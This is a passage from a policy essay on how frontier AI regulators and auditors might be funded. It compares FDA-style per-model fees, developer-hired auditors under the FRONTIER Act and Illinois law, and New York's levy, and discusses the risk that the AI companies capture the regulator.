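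But it would be an unreliable way to pay salaries. If the ten companies released 20 models instead of 30, a unit that relied on a $5.3 million fee per model would lose about $53 million, the cost of 53 reviewers. Under the FDA's split, application fees raise only a fifth of the money, so each developer would pay $1.07 million per model plus $12.8 million a year. The same fall in releases would then cost the unit less than $11 million.

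Developers could also avoid the fee much more easily than drug companies can. A new drug is a distinct product, but an AI company can call a new model an update or combine several improvements in one release. It could also keep its strongest model for internal use and pay nothing. Reviewers would receive more income when companies launched more models, which could discourage them from recommending delays.

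### Auditors hired by the developer

Private audit needs the least public money. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. That commitment is voluntary, and the companies will choose their auditors before the minimum standards for their internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

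The FRONTIER Act contains two kinds of audit. Under the first, a developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would hire an auditor each year. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make payment depend on the result. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own safety framework, so a developer that followed a weak framework would pass.

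The second audit would assess whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. It would apply to companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each company would hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. To get a licence, the organisation would submit its methods and its staff's qualifications, and show that it was independent of the AI industry. It would then have access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems.

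At least every six months, the organisation would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the text first. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it would fix, and the organisation would have another seven days to judge whether that was enough. The government could order a further assessment to reproduce the findings. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model.

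This could save a small agency a lot of work. Six developers would produce at least 12 reports a year, which a few experts could read closely. But those experts would also have to judge each organisation's methods before licensing it. Because the bill's only fee covers registration, Congress would have to fund that work through appropriations.

The scheme's main weakness is that the developer still chooses its examiner and presumably pays it. Only the rules for the first audit ban tying payment to results; for the second, the Commerce Department would write conflict-of-interest rules. The bill also protects licensed organisations from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Without this protection, few firms might take the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them, but it also removes one reason to be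 careful. The bill partly offsets this by requiring the department to revoke an organisation's licence if models it verified prove inadequately safe, unless it had flagged the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

RAISE Act 2.0 would create similar examiners, licensed by New York. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that the examiners need the same technical background as company researchers, or companies could "run circles around them". Snyder said the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had only a few days and limited access to company information.

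### When ten companies supply the money

The FDA spreads its program fees over more than 2,800 products, so it can displease any one company without risking much of its budget. An AI regulator funded equally by ten companies would get a tenth of its budget from each. If one withheld its $16 million during a lawsuit, a 160-person unit would lose funding for 16 reviewers. If fees were based on revenue and one company had 40% of the total revenue, it would fund 64 reviewers. Ten companies can also agree on a common position more easily than hundreds can.

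Supporters of levies can reply that a pooled, fixed charge removes most of the link between payment and leniency. The developer pays the same whatever the reviewers find, and it would lose the right to operate if it refused to pay. New York's charge also has no expiry date, and the act gives companies no part in setting it, so there will be no equivalent of the FDA's renewal talks.

I find this reply mostly convincing about the fee itself. The Department of Financial Services' record offers some support for it. Harris credits the department's virtual currency team with keeping FTX, Voyager and Celsius out of New York before they collapsed. Had the department regulated those companies, they would presumably have paid for their supervision. But that is the department's own account, and turning away a new payer is easier than confronting one that already supplies a tenth of the budget.

 

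A levy doesn't settle how large the office should be. The companies have a strong incentive to argue for a small one and, as in Stigler's theory, voters have little reason to resist. The companies can also support federal efforts to override state AI laws. If those efforts succeeded, the office would probably lose both its income and its powers. A legal minimum number of technical staff would help keep the office from being too small. A reserve worth a year's costs would let it keep working through a dispute with its largest payer.

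Private auditors would depend on individual companies far more. If five firms shared ten developers, each would have two clients on average, and losing one would halve its income. If a rule capped each developer's share of an auditor's income at 15%, a specialist firm would need at least seven clients, so ten developers could support only one such firm. Large accounting firms could meet the rule easily because they have thousands of other clients, but most of their staff have never tested a frontier model.

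The regulator could avoid much of this by choosing the auditor and paying it from a levy. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with a similar change at industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just under the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed rate from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the effect was due to the source of payment. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than a model's hidden abilities.

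Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the industry had captured New York's office, because the act doesn't require the office to publish its reviewers' conclusions. The FRONTIER Act would make this easier by requiring developers to publish redacted assessment reports and letting the government review redactions that looked too broad. New York could apply the same rules to the examiners in RAISE Act 2.0. It could also assign the examiners to companies itself and pay them from the pro rata charge.
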